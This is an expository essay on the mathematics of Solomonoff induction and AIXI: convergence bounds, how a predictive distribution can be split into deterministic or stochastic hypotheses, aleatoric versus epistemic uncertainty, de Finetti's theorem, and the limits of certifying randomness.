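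Theorem 14 removes the constant only if we can choose the weights to suit the machine. In the exact identity, the weight of a semimeasure is the combined weight of all headers whose machines generate it. This need not equal $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the usual weight in the universal mixture. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes the two constructions as equal up to a constant that "can be eliminated", which is correct if the weights are free, but not if they are fixed at $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, strengthens the theorem by showing that the list of semimeasures can stay fixed, under mild conditions on how a program generates the list. We can then match every Solomonoff prior by changing only the weights, which are computable and sum to exactly one.

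Dominance alone is a weaker property. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines $M$ as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, then looks for a machine that generates it. Wood and colleagues show that this definition admits additional priors by building a dominant semimeasure that loses no probability at the first bit, whereas every universal mixture loses some at every step.

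### How quickly the forecasts improve

The identity puts the true coin among the hypotheses, but a mixture also contains infinitely many wrong ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that their influence on the forecasts has a finite total. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the sequence, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{x_{1:t}}\mu(x_{<t})\bigl(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2< K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1).$$

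The left side is the squared error of the forecast for heads plus that of the forecast for tails, averaged over the histories that $\mu$ might produce and summed over all tosses. The $O(1)$ term is a constant that depends on the universal machine but not on $\mu$.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives a proof for mixtures in three main steps. On each toss, the squared errors sum to at most the relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast. Adding these averages over $n$ tosses gives the average of $\ln(\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n}))$ for the whole record. The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $w$, so the ratio inside this logarithm is at most $1/w$. With $w=2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, without the additional constant.

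For a coin whose distribution takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is $100\times0.693\approx69.3$. A forecast for heads that is wrong by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so an endless series of tosses can contain at most about 6,930 such forecasts on average. The bound doesn't limit how late they can occur. With $M$ instead of the mixture, the constant must be added.

The bound depends on the complexity of the rule that generates the tosses, but not on the complexity of the record. This is because a fair coin gives any record of a million tosses a probability of only $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which cancels the record's million literal bits in the ratio. $M$'s forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability one, though they can still fail on exceptional sequences.

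### If every hypothesis had to be a finite program

One might object that an endless tape of literal bits is not really a program. On a stricter view of determinism, each hypothesis is a finite program that receives no further input and fixes the whole infinite sequence. The corresponding predictor uses $D(x)$, the total weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the finite programs whose sequences begin with $x$. As before, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all programs sum to at most one.

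With probability one, every deterministic program eventually makes a wrong prediction about a fair coin. The coin has probability zero of producing any particular infinite sequence, and there are only countably many finite programs, so the probability that it produces a sequence predicted by any of them is a countable sum of zeros, which is zero. At any given time, however, some programs have made no wrong predictions, because there is always a finite program that prints the record so far and continues with zeros.

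$D$ also fails to dominate the fair coin. Choose any small number $\varepsilon$. Some finite set of $N$ sequences carries all of $D$'s weight except at most $\varepsilon$. These sequences have at most $N$ different beginnings of length $n$, so the other strings of that length, at least $2^n-N$ of them, share a weight of at most $\varepsilon$. At least one of those strings satisfies

$$D(x)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2^n-N}.$$

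For large $n$, the right side is close to $\varepsilon\,2^{-n}$, while the fair coin gives the string probability $2^{-n}$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed factor covers every string. For example, suppose that the sequences have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first ten leave a total weight of 1/1,024 for the rest. Of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty tosses, at least 1,048,566 have to share that remaining weight, so on average they get less than a thousandth of the probability that the coin gives them.

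The failure is extremely slow, however. Take all finite programs that contain a list of $m$ literal bits, print the list, and then print zeros. Besides the list, such a program needs a header and a description of $m$, which together take $b$ bits, so its weight is $2^{-b-m}$. For a record $x$ of $n\le m$ tosses, there are $2^{m-n}$ lists that begin with $x$. Their combined weight is

$$2^{m-n}\cdot2^{-b-m}=2^{-b}\,2^{-n}.$$

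Together, these programs imitate a fair coin exactly until toss $m$, which requires $b$ bits. The number $m$ can be enormous and still have a short description. If 60 bits are enough for the header and the number $10^{100}$, the same three-step argument limits the total squared error over the first $10^{100}$ tosses to $60\ln2\approx41.6$. Beyond that point, programs with a larger $m$ are needed. The required $b$ grows without limit as the tosses continue, but it can grow more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

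An agent with strictly deterministic hypotheses would therefore predict a fair coin almost correctly for as long as could matter, but it would lose the finite bound on its total error. $M$ differs because of the unread tape. A single endless tape has weight zero in $M$, but the uncountably many tapes behind the copying header have a combined weight of $2^{-c}$. The tables in the previous section could reproduce every stochastic environment only because the lifetime was finite. Over an infinite lifetime, no countable mixture of fixed sequences equals a fair coin.

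### Environments that respond to actions

AIXI's programs receive the agent's actions as well as their own bits, and the literature is less complete for this case. Veness and colleagues write that the program formula for AIXI "can be shown to be formally equivalent" to one that sums over stochastic environments $\rho$ with weights $2^{-K(\rho)}$, but they don't give a proof. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, conclude that an agent with beliefs over computable deterministic environments acts identically to one with beliefs over a much larger, stochastic class. They cite Wood and colleagues for the exact identity behind this conclusion, but that theorem concerns sequences without actions.

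Half of the extension is easy. Fix a sequence of actions $a_{1:m}$ and let every machine read it on a separate tape. The steps of Lemma 10 then go through unchanged, and they give

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}=\sum_i2^{-\ell(I(i))}\lambda_{T_i}(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

where the condition on the left again means that the output begins with these percepts. Each component on the right may be stochastic, and the headers don't depend on the actions.

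It remains to show that these components include every lower semicomputable environment. Sterkenburg's method of assigning tapes in stages seems to work here if one applies it separately to each sequence of actions and always takes the tapes for a new percept from those that led to the history before it. An environment's earlier percepts would then never depend on later actions. The exact identity for interactive environments is therefore very plausible, but Veness and colleagues assert it without proof, as do Sunehag and Hutter.

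If the identity holds, the program formula and the stochastic formula must yield the same actions, because AIXI's hypotheses affect its choices only through the percept probabilities.

Veness and colleagues prove the convergence bound for interactive environments, showing that the mixture's total expected squared error is at most $K(\mu)\ln2$ for every sequence of actions. Their proof is for proper probability distributions, but AIXI's mixture also contains semimeasures. To include these, we can treat the missing probability as an extra percept that the true environment never produces, and the inequality still holds. The proof also works if a fixed policy chooses the actions in response to the percepts. An agent that watches the 100-bit coin therefore has the same limit of 69.3 on its total expected squared error, whatever actions it takes.

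### Why a constant factor can change an action

This bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. A passive predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted, so a poor choice of weights causes a limited number of mistakes. But an agent can avoid the action that would have corrected its weights.

An example needs only two candidate environments. In both, the agent watches a fair coin, receives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, and may press a button once. Pressing the button permanently raises the reward to 1 in the first environment and lowers it to 0 in the second. One agent starts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two environments, and another starts with 0.3 and 0.7. The two agents' weights for each environment differ by at most a factor of two.

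The first agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per cycle after pressing the button, so it presses. The second expects 0.3, so it does not. Both predict the coin perfectly. As long as the second agent does not press, the two environments give every percept the same probability, so its weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7. The convergence theorem holds for this agent, but the agent may still be getting only half the reward it could.

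For the full AIXI agent, the weights come from the choice of universal machine, which Sterkenburg describes as precisely the choice of a Bayesian prior. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* uses a simple example to show that the probability of a single string can depend drastically on the machine. The choice can also determine how the agent acts, as Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, they construct a universal mixture that gives a large weight to environments in which departing from the policy leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI with this mixture follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than some small amount of reward. The mixture still contains every lower semicomputable environment and agrees with every other universal mixture up to a constant. It would therefore predict a fair coin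 as reliably as the theorems guarantee, but the agent using it might never try an action that the policy leaves out.

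## Whether AIXI's beliefs separate randomness from ignorance

AIXI makes the same forecasts whether one sums over deterministic programs or over environments that may be stochastic, as long as the weights match. All of the agent's uncertainty about a coin looks like ignorance in the sum over programs, but part of it looks like chance in the sum over environments.

This suggests an argument with three premises: AIXI's actions depend only on its predictive distribution, that distribution can be decomposed into a weighted sum of hypotheses in many ways, and these decompositions divide the same uncertainty differently between chance and ignorance. If all three are true, AIXI's behaviour cannot show how much of its uncertainty is ignorance and how much is chance.

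A third coin, C, makes the premises easy to check. It lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which is true.

### Actions depend only on the predictive distribution

The predictive distribution has to cover whole sequences of percepts, not only the next one. Coins A and C both have a 0.5 probability of heads on the first toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for coin A and 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 for coin C. An agent can therefore have good reason to treat the two coins differently.

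As with AIμ, the hypotheses behind these probabilities make no further difference. A theorem in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* states that the expected reward of a fixed policy is linear in the environment:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

The left side doesn't mention any hypotheses, so every decomposition of $\xi$ must give the same total on the right.

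The same theorem shows that the best achievable reward $V^*$ is convex, which means that

$$V_\xi^*\le\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^*.$$

The right side is the reward the agent could expect if someone told it the true hypothesis before it acted, and it depends on the decomposition. If a correct guess of coin C's first toss earns 1, the left side is 0.5. The right side is 0.9 if the hypotheses are the two possible coins, and 1 if they are recordings of the tosses. AIXI maximizes the left side, so the gap doesn't affect its actions, although some other decision rules use the individual hypotheses.

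AIXI can decide whether an experiment is worthwhile without separating ignorance from chance. Suppose a winning bet earns a reward of 1, and AIXI can give up some reward to watch one toss before betting on the next. With coin C, it should bet that the second toss will match the first, which happens with probability 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82. Without watching, it wins half the time, so it would give up as much as 0.32 to watch. With coin A, two tosses match with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so it would give up nothing. An agent that separated ignorance from chance would make the same choices, but AIXI needs only the probabilities of pairs of tosses to make them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that maximizing reward under the updated weights is the same as maximizing it under the original mixture, given the history.

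Ties are a possible exception. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that several policies can be optimal, so the definition doesn't pick out a single agent. A tie-breaking rule could use the weights of individual hypotheses, but Hutter suggests taking the first optimal policy in alphabetical order, which doesn't use them.

### The same forecasts from different hypotheses

Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997), in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, point out that a probability distribution over sequences generally has infinitely many decompositions. Their example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, but coin C also works. One decomposition has two hypotheses, a coin with bias 0.9 and a coin with bias 0.1. Another has a single hypothesis, a process that gives heads probability 0.5 on the first toss, 0.82 after one head, and so on. A third has one deterministic hypothesis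 for every infinite sequence of heads and tails, weighted according to the probabilities of coin C.

Defining AIXI by a weighted list of environments does not settle whether its beliefs separate randomness from ignorance, because the formula with programs defines the agent equally well. Even the list represents coin C in more than one way. It contains the 0.9 coin and the 0.1 coin separately, and also the single process that combines them, because a program can compute that process's probabilities. *On the Computability of AIXI* goes further and counts the universal mixture $\xi$ among its own hypotheses. AIXI therefore considers it possible that the world's chances are exactly the agent's own initial beliefs.

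### Splitting the entropy

To compare the decompositions, we need a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a toss with probability $p$ of heads is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a toss whose outcome is certain. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the standard way to split it. For the next percept $X$ after a history $h$,

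$$H(X\mid h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,H_\nu(X\mid h)+I(\nu;X\mid h).$$

The sum on the right is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis, and researchers usually call it aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information between the hypothesis and the percept, is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is how much the agent's uncertainty about $X$ would fall, on average, if the agent learned the true hypothesis.

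For the first toss of coin C, the total uncertainty is one bit. With the two biased coins as hypotheses, the average entropy is $H(0.9)=0.469$, so the aleatoric part is 0.469 bits and the epistemic part is 0.531. With deterministic sequences as hypotheses, nothing remains uncertain once the agent knows the hypothesis, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1. The table also gives the splits after one head and after a very long series of tosses, with the aleatoric part first in every cell.

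| Hypotheses | Before any toss | After one head | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two biased coins | 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.469 + 0.211 | 0.469 + 0 |
| Fixed infinite sequences | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0.680 | 0 + 0.469 |
| One combined process | 1 + 0 | 0.680 + 0 | 0.469 + 0 |
| Total, for all three | 1 | 0.680 | 0.469 |

Total uncertainty is the same in all three cases because the forecasts are the same. With the two coins as hypotheses, the epistemic part disappears as the agent learns, as the textbook definition requires. With fixed sequences, 0.469 bits of "ignorance" remain however long the agent watches. With the combined process, the part labelled as chance shrinks as the agent learns, although by definition learning can't reduce it.

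In an example from Young, the split can reverse while the forecast stays the same. Let $J$ and $Y$ be independent fair bits, where $J$ is the hidden hypothesis and $Y$ is what the agent must predict. Knowing $J$ would not help predict $Y$, so the whole bit of uncertainty about $Y$ is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether $J$ and $Y$ differ. The probability that $Y$ is 1 is still 1/2, but anyone who knew $J$ could now work out $Y$, so under the formula the whole bit is now epistemic.

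### Krueger's puzzle about five tosses

Krueger's question came from a puzzle about belief. An agent is about to see five tosses of a coin and considers the sequences HTTHT and HHTTH equally likely. The first toss lands heads. If the agent suspects that the coin is biased, this is evidence of a bias towards heads, which favours HHTTH because it has more heads still to come. One could also argue that the agent should still consider the sequences equally likely, since both begin with a head. Krueger found the appeal to bias clearly correct, but he thought it required a distinction between chance and ignorance, which he doubted AIXI makes. He therefore wondered whether AIXI was doing something wrong, or whether people who model coins with an unknown bias were.

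In reply, Charlie Steiner suggested a calculation with coins of bias 0.1 and 0.9, which is the case of coin C. Before the first toss,

$$P(\text{HTTHT})=\tfrac12(0.9^2\cdot0.1^3)+\tfrac12(0.1^2\cdot0.9^3)=0.00405,$$

$$P(\text{HHTTH})=\tfrac12(0.9^3\cdot0.1^2)+\tfrac12(0.1^3\cdot0.9^2)=0.00405.$$

The first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, so after a head both sequences have probability 0.00405/0.5 = 0.0081. They remain equally likely, even though the next toss now lands heads with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

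The equality doesn't depend on the numbers. If two sequences $x$ and $y$ both entail the evidence $E$, then conditioning on $E$ divides both probabilities by $P(E)$:

$$\frac{P(x\mid E)}{P(y\mid E)}=\frac{P(x)/P(E)}{P(y)/P(E)}=\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}.$$

The first head does count against the ending TTHT, but the appeal to bias leaves out that TTHT started out more probable than HTTH. Before any toss, the probability that tosses two to five would be TTHT was 0.0369, compared with 0.0081 for HTTH, because a strongly biased coin of either kind is more likely to produce three matching tosses out of four than two heads and two tails. The first head lowers the probability of TTHT to 0.0081 and leaves that of HTTH unchanged. Most of the 0.82 probability of another head goes to the ending HHHH, which has a probability of about 0.59.

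An agent with only deterministic hypotheses gets the same answers by weighting 32 recordings of five tosses, just as it did with the eight recordings of coin B. The statisticians Krueger had in mind aren't making a mistake either. If every bias from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, each sequence that begins with a head and has two or three heads in total has probability 1/60 before the first toss and 1/30 after it lands heads, while the probability of another head rises from 1/2 to 2/3. None of these calculations requires a separate notion of chance.

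Krueger quoted the puzzle without naming its author. It may come from the philosopher Paul Teller, whose 1973 paper *Conditionalization and Observation* uses the same principle to defend updating by conditional probability. The principle is that two equally credible propositions should stay equally credible when the agent learns something both entail.

### De Finetti's theorem and the unknown bias

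The calculations treated the coin's bias as an unknown fact. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probabilities express an agent's information, showed in the 1930s how to derive such a bias from beliefs about tosses alone. His theorem applies to an infinite sequence that is exchangeable, meaning that reordering any finite series of outcomes doesn't change the probability the agent assigns to it. For a coin, this makes HHT, HTH and THH equally likely.

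Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, state the theorem in general form. For coin tosses, it says that there is exactly one probability distribution $\pi$ over biases $\theta$ such that every series of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads has probability

$$P(x_{1:n})=\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

By the same theorem, the fraction of heads approaches, with probability one, a limit whose distribution is $\pi$. For coin C, $\pi$ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1.

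An agent that considers the order of the tosses irrelevant will therefore bet exactly as if the coin had a real but unknown bias, but this doesn't establish that the bias exists. Fortini and Petrone give the example of draws from an urn that contains balls of two colours. The theorem's formula describes the draws as if someone first picked the urn's composition at random and then drew from it, when in reality the composition is fixed and unknown. They describe exchangeability as an expression of the agent's information, not a physical property of the draws, and add that the usual wording of the theorem may mislead readers into thinking there is a true distribution to find.

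The result also depends on an unlimited series of tosses. Suppose an agent will draw two cards without replacement, one marked H and one marked T. HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so order doesn't affect the probability, but no mixture of coins gives these probabilities. The mixture would have to give two heads probability zero, which requires every coin with positive weight to always land tails. It would also have to give two tails probability zero, which requires every such coin to always land heads.

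AIXI's beliefs aren't exchangeable. An exchangeable forecast depends only on how many heads and tails have occurred. AIXI should expect a head after a long record of HTHTHT…, but may give it a probability near 1/2 after a patternless record with the same counts. De Finetti's theorem therefore applies to some of AIXI's hypotheses, such as the combined process for coin C, but not to the whole mixture.

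### Decompositions that match what the agent can learn

De Finetti's $\pi$ is unique because the theorem allows only coins with a constant bias as hypotheses. Jackson and colleagues look for a less restrictive criterion that still selects one decomposition, and they impose two conditions. A decomposition must be learnable, which means that an observer who watches for long enough will make nearly the same predictions as someone who knows the true hypothesis. It must also provide patterns, which means that past outcomes have almost no effect on forecasts of the distant future made by someone who knows the true hypothesis.

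For coin C, the two biased coins meet both conditions. Fixed infinite sequences aren't learnable, because however many tosses an observer watches, they can't predict the next one as well as someone who knows the sequence. The combined process doesn't provide patterns, because someone who knows only its probabilities will change their forecast of a distant toss after a run of heads. The criterion therefore selects the decomposition whose epistemic part is what the agent can learn from the tosses. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) call this the natural representation in the published version, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*.

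This limits what the non-uniqueness argument proves. AIXI's behaviour doesn't reveal which hypotheses it "really" uses, but its forecasts over an endless future can still favour one decomposition over the others. However, the uniqueness theorem requires outcomes in the near future to become almost independent of those in the distant future once the observer has seen enough. Jackson and colleagues describe a process that violates this condition because new coins with unknown biases keep coming into use, so there is always something important left to learn. If every bias is equally likely, a program can compute the probabilities of this process by keeping a separate tally for each coin, so AIXI's mixture includes the process. The theorem therefore covers AIXI's beliefs about many simple processes but not its beliefs as a whole.

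Even where the theorem applies, the decomposition is unique only in the long run. For example, a fair coin can also be described as an equal mixture of two processes, which give the first toss a 2/3 and a 1/3 chance of heads and make every later toss fair. Both descriptions satisfy the conditions, and Jackson and colleagues count them as equivalent. But they divide the first toss's one bit of entropy differently. With the fair coin as the only hypothesis, the whole bit is randomness, while with the two processes as hypotheses, 0.918 bits are randomness and 0.082 are ignorance.

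### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Many researchers treat chance as a property of the process. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines aleatoric uncertainty as unpredictability that remains even when the agent knows the environment's probabilities. It borrows a contrast from economics between roulette lotteries, whose probabilities can be measured by experiment, and horse lotteries, whose probabilities reflect someone's beliefs. Its example of chance is the shape of the next piece in Tetris. But a Tetris program usually picks its pieces with a pseudorandom generator, so whether the shape is a matter of chance again depends on the description.

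Someone who believes in real chances can accept the whole non-uniqueness argument, because it concerns AIXI's behaviour and not the world. Hutter contrasts the objective probabilities of casinos and quantum physics with the subjective probabilities of a belief, and describes Solomonoff's convergence theorem as showing that the subjective ones approach the objective ones. If objective probabilities exist, they provide their own way to separate randomness from ignorance. Suppose coin C really has a 0.9 chance of heads and has landed heads once. A forecast of 0.82 then has an average logarithmic loss of 0.505 bits, of which 0.469 come from the coin's randomness and 0.036 from the forecaster's remaining ignorance. The agent can't calculate this split, because it doesn't know the true bias. With the two coins as hypotheses, its own estimate of the part due to ignorance is 0.211 bits, since it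 still gives the other coin a probability of one in ten.

The opposite view is that all uncertainty is ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is in the Mind* argues for it with card problems. Someone draws two cards from a pack of four, which holds the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If they say they have at least one ace, the probability that they have both aces is 1/5. If they say they have the ace of spades, it is 1/3. The same hand can lead to either probability, so the difference lies in what the listener knows. This view fits AIXI's formula with deterministic programs, but the agent's behaviour supports it no more than it supports real chance.

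Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the two-way division itself causes the trouble. Machine-learning researchers use it to describe how uncertain a model is, how much additional data would help, how accurate the model's predictions are, and how much the data vary, which are too many things for two terms to cover. They propose to start from a decision and define uncertainty as the loss the agent expects from the choice it considers best. The reducible part is how much the agent expects that loss to fall after it sees more data.

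For an ideal Bayesian agent such as AIXI, this proposal avoids the non-uniqueness problem because both quantities depend only on the predictive distribution. With logarithmic loss, the agent's uncertainty about the next toss of coin C is one bit. It expects this to fall by 0.320 bits after one toss and by 0.531 bits in the long run, whichever hypotheses we use to express its beliefs. But the mutual-information term is 0.531, 1 or 0 depending on the decomposition. Bickford Smith and colleagues make a related criticism of BALD, a popular rule that uses mutual information to choose new data. They regard it as an estimate of how much uncertainty can be reduced in the long run, which can be highly inaccurate.

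Researchers have not agreed on what should replace the old division. Bickford Smith and colleagues keep a model's uncertainty separate from any check against outside data, while *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) includes that check in its measure of risk as a bias term. Young keeps the term "epistemic" but divides epistemic uncertainty according to which data would reduce it. In Young's main example, a predictor must forecast a hidden bit $J$ that a second source would reveal, but all its training data are fair coin flips from a first source. More data from the first source never reduce the one bit of uncertainty about $J$, while a single observation of the second source removes it. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of collecting data. AIXI collects data by following a policy, so its own choices determine whether it ever sees the second source.

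## Whether a single history can show that a process is random

AIXI's evidence about any source is a single history, which the agent can extend but never restart. A million heads in a row would be strong evidence against a fair coin. Identifying a history that would be evidence for a fair coin is harder, because every sequence of a million tosses is equally probable if the coin is fair, including a million heads.

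### Random sequences and incompressible ones

In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined what it means for one infinite sequence to be random: it has to pass every statistical test that a program could carry out. One such test checks whether the fraction of heads approaches the right value. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, use an equivalent definition due to Leonid Levin. A sequence $\omega$ is Martin-Löf random for a computable distribution $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

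$$M(\omega_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})\quad\text{for all }n.$$

The definition can be read in terms of betting. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that are fair if $\mu$ is true, and a gambler starts with one dollar and divides the money on each toss according to $M$'s forecasts. After $n$ tosses the gambler has $M(\omega_{1:n})/\mu(\omega_{1:n})$ dollars. On a random sequence, the gambler's money never exceeds $c$ dollars. The logarithm of the upper limit of this amount is the sequence's randomness deficiency.

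For example, if $M$ gives a record of a thousand heads the probability $2^{-20}$, the gambler has won $2^{980}$ dollars from a bookmaker who believed the coin was fair. When $\mu$ is true, the probability that the gambler's fortune ever reaches $2^k$ dollars is at most $2^{-k}$. A deficiency of 20 bits therefore has a probability of at most about one in a million. With probability one, a process with distribution $\mu$ produces a sequence that is random for $\mu$.

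For a fair coin, $\mu(\omega_{1:n})=2^{-n}$. A program of length $\ell$ that prints the first $n$ tosses contributes at least $2^{-\ell}$ to $M$, so if the sequence is random, $\ell$ is at least $n-\log_2 c$. The program can therefore be at most $\log_2 c$ bits shorter than the tosses it prints, however large $n$ is. The converse also holds, so a sequence of fair coin tosses is random exactly when it is incompressible in this sense.

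The definition applies only to infinite sequences. Any finite record can be the start of a random sequence or of a sequence that continues with zeros forever, so at any given time an agent could know only the gambler's fortune so far. The definition also doesn't consider how the sequence was produced. A machine that plays back an endless recording of quantum coin tosses is a deterministic environment, but its output is as random as the original tosses.

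### Why no program can certify incompressibility

Almost all long strings are incompressible. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of $n$ bits has a program that short. But Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any given program can confirm the incompressibility of individual strings only up to some level of complexity.

Suppose a checking program of 5,000 bits takes a string and a number, and answers "yes" only if the string's complexity is greater than the number. A second program could run the checker on every string in parallel, with the number 10,000, and print the first string that gets a "yes". This program consists of the checker, the number 10,000 and a few instructions, so it might be 5,100 bits long. Any string it prints would therefore have a complexity of at most 5,100 bits, which contradicts the checker's "yes".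 So the checker can never answer "yes" for the number 10,000, although more than 99.9% of all strings of 10,100 bits have a complexity greater than 10,000.

Evidence about randomness is therefore one-sided. Anyone can prove that a record is compressible by running a short program that prints it, but a failed search for such a program doesn't rule out the programs nobody has tried. Similarly, because $M$ is lower semicomputable, estimates of the gambler's fortune only rise, so a computation can show that the fortune is large but never that it has stayed small.

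### A quantum coin, a generator and an encrypted text

AIXI doesn't have the limits of a checking program, because its formula uses $M$ itself rather than an approximation. Three examples show what an ideal predictor with access to $M$ would learn from sources whose output looks alike, with about as many ones as zeros and no visible pattern.

The first source is a fair quantum coin. The predictor's forecasts approach 1/2 and stay there because the copying program keeps most of its share of the weight. The forecasts never establish that the source is random.

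The second source is a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long series of bits. Suppose the generator takes 1,000 bits to describe and its seed has 128 bits, while the header of the copying program has 10. After somewhat more than 128 bits of output, usually only the right seed still fits, and the weight of the generator with that seed stays at $2^{-1128}$. The copying program's weight after $n$ bits is $2^{-10-n}$. If these are the main contributions, the two are equal at $n=1{,}118$. Ten bits earlier the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of copying, and ten bits later they favour the generator by the same ratio. The forecasts therefore go from about 1/2 to near certainty within some twenty bits, after more than a thousand bits in which the source was indistinguishable from a coin.

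A real coin is very unlikely to cause the same change in the predictor's beliefs, because the chance that its first 1,118 tosses match the output of one of the $2^{128}$ seeds is at most $2^{-990}$. But the ideal predictor has unlimited computation. A physical computer might have to try an astronomical number of seeds, and a predictor whose prior penalises running time could go on treating the generator's output as noise.

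The third source is a text encrypted with a one-time pad, which Charlie Steiner brought up in his reply to Krueger. The sender tosses a fair coin for every bit of the text and flips the bit if the coin lands heads. Every possible ciphertext is then equally likely, whatever the text was. The hypotheses "quantum coin" and "encrypted novel" give each record the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. The predictor forecasts 1/2 forever, and no better forecast exists.

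This changes if the pad arrives later. Suppose the text has 10,000 letters of eight bits each, and the predictor sees 80,000 bits of ciphertext followed by the 80,000 bits of the pad. Either record would be incompressible by itself, but together they determine the text. English contains roughly one bit of information per letter, so once the predictor has found the connection, the pad provides only about 10,000 bits of new information. The predictor could not have inferred from the ciphertext alone that it would later help predict the pad.

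### Two-part descriptions and sophistication

Hutter observed that noise makes a history complex while its probability law stays simple. This suggests describing a string in two parts, a rule and the noise that the rule does not determine. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this in the 1970s. The first part specifies a finite set $S$ that contains the string $x$, and the second gives the position of $x$ in that set. Together they take about $K(S)+\log_2|S|$ bits.

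Suppose a series of 1,000 tosses has 800 heads, 80 of them in the first 100 tosses, and no other pattern. If describing the set of all series of that length takes 20 bits, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Set that contains the series | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series of 1,000 tosses | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| All series with 800 heads | 30 | 717 | 747 |
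| The same, but with the first 100 tosses fixed | 102 | 645 | 747 |
| This series alone | 747 | 0 | 747 |

The ten extra bits that state the number of heads save 283 bits in the second part. After that, the description can't get any shorter, and every further bit in the first part only memorizes one bit of noise. The Kolmogorov structure function records this trade-off. For each budget of $b$ bits, it gives the size of the smallest set one can describe:

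$$h_x(b)=\min\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le b\}.$$

Here it drops from 1,000 to 717 between 20 and 30 bits, then falls by one for every extra bit until it reaches zero. The point where the steep part ends separates the rule from the noise. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, measures the length of the rule. In its set-based form, it is the length of the shortest first part that brings the total to within a small, fixed allowance of the minimum, which is 30 bits in the example. A series of a thousand heads has a simple rule and no noise, so its sophistication is also low and its complexity is tiny.

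This division need not match the one between chance and determinism, as the generator shows. Once the record is long enough, a good two-part description specifies the set of all the generator's outputs, which takes about 1,000 bits, and then the 128-bit seed. The seed therefore counts as noise, even though it is a fixed fact about a deterministic machine. Before about bit 1,118, specifying the set as "all series of this length" gives a shorter total, so the whole record counts as noise.

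The allowance also matters when the evidence is weak. Suppose 540 of 1,000 tosses had landed heads. A fair coin lands at least that far from 500 in about one series in eighty. Stating the number of heads again takes 10 bits, but it shortens the rest of the description by about 10, so the descriptions with and without it both take 1,020 bits. With a small allowance, the excess of heads can count as part of the rule or as part of the noise.

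No program can compute the structure function or the sophistication of every string, since both depend on $K$. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence that isn't random for any computable distribution, so it can't be divided into a computable law and noise. Such sequences are called absolutely non-stochastic.

### Random sequences on which the universal prior fails

Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds with probability one, so it can fail on individual sequences. Hutter and Muchnik showed that, for some universal semimeasures, these exceptions include Martin-Löf random sequences. A standard textbook had contained a proof that convergence holds on every Martin-Löf random sequence, as one might expect because $M$ itself appears in the definition of randomness. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that the proof turned out, "quite unexpectedly", to have a loophole.

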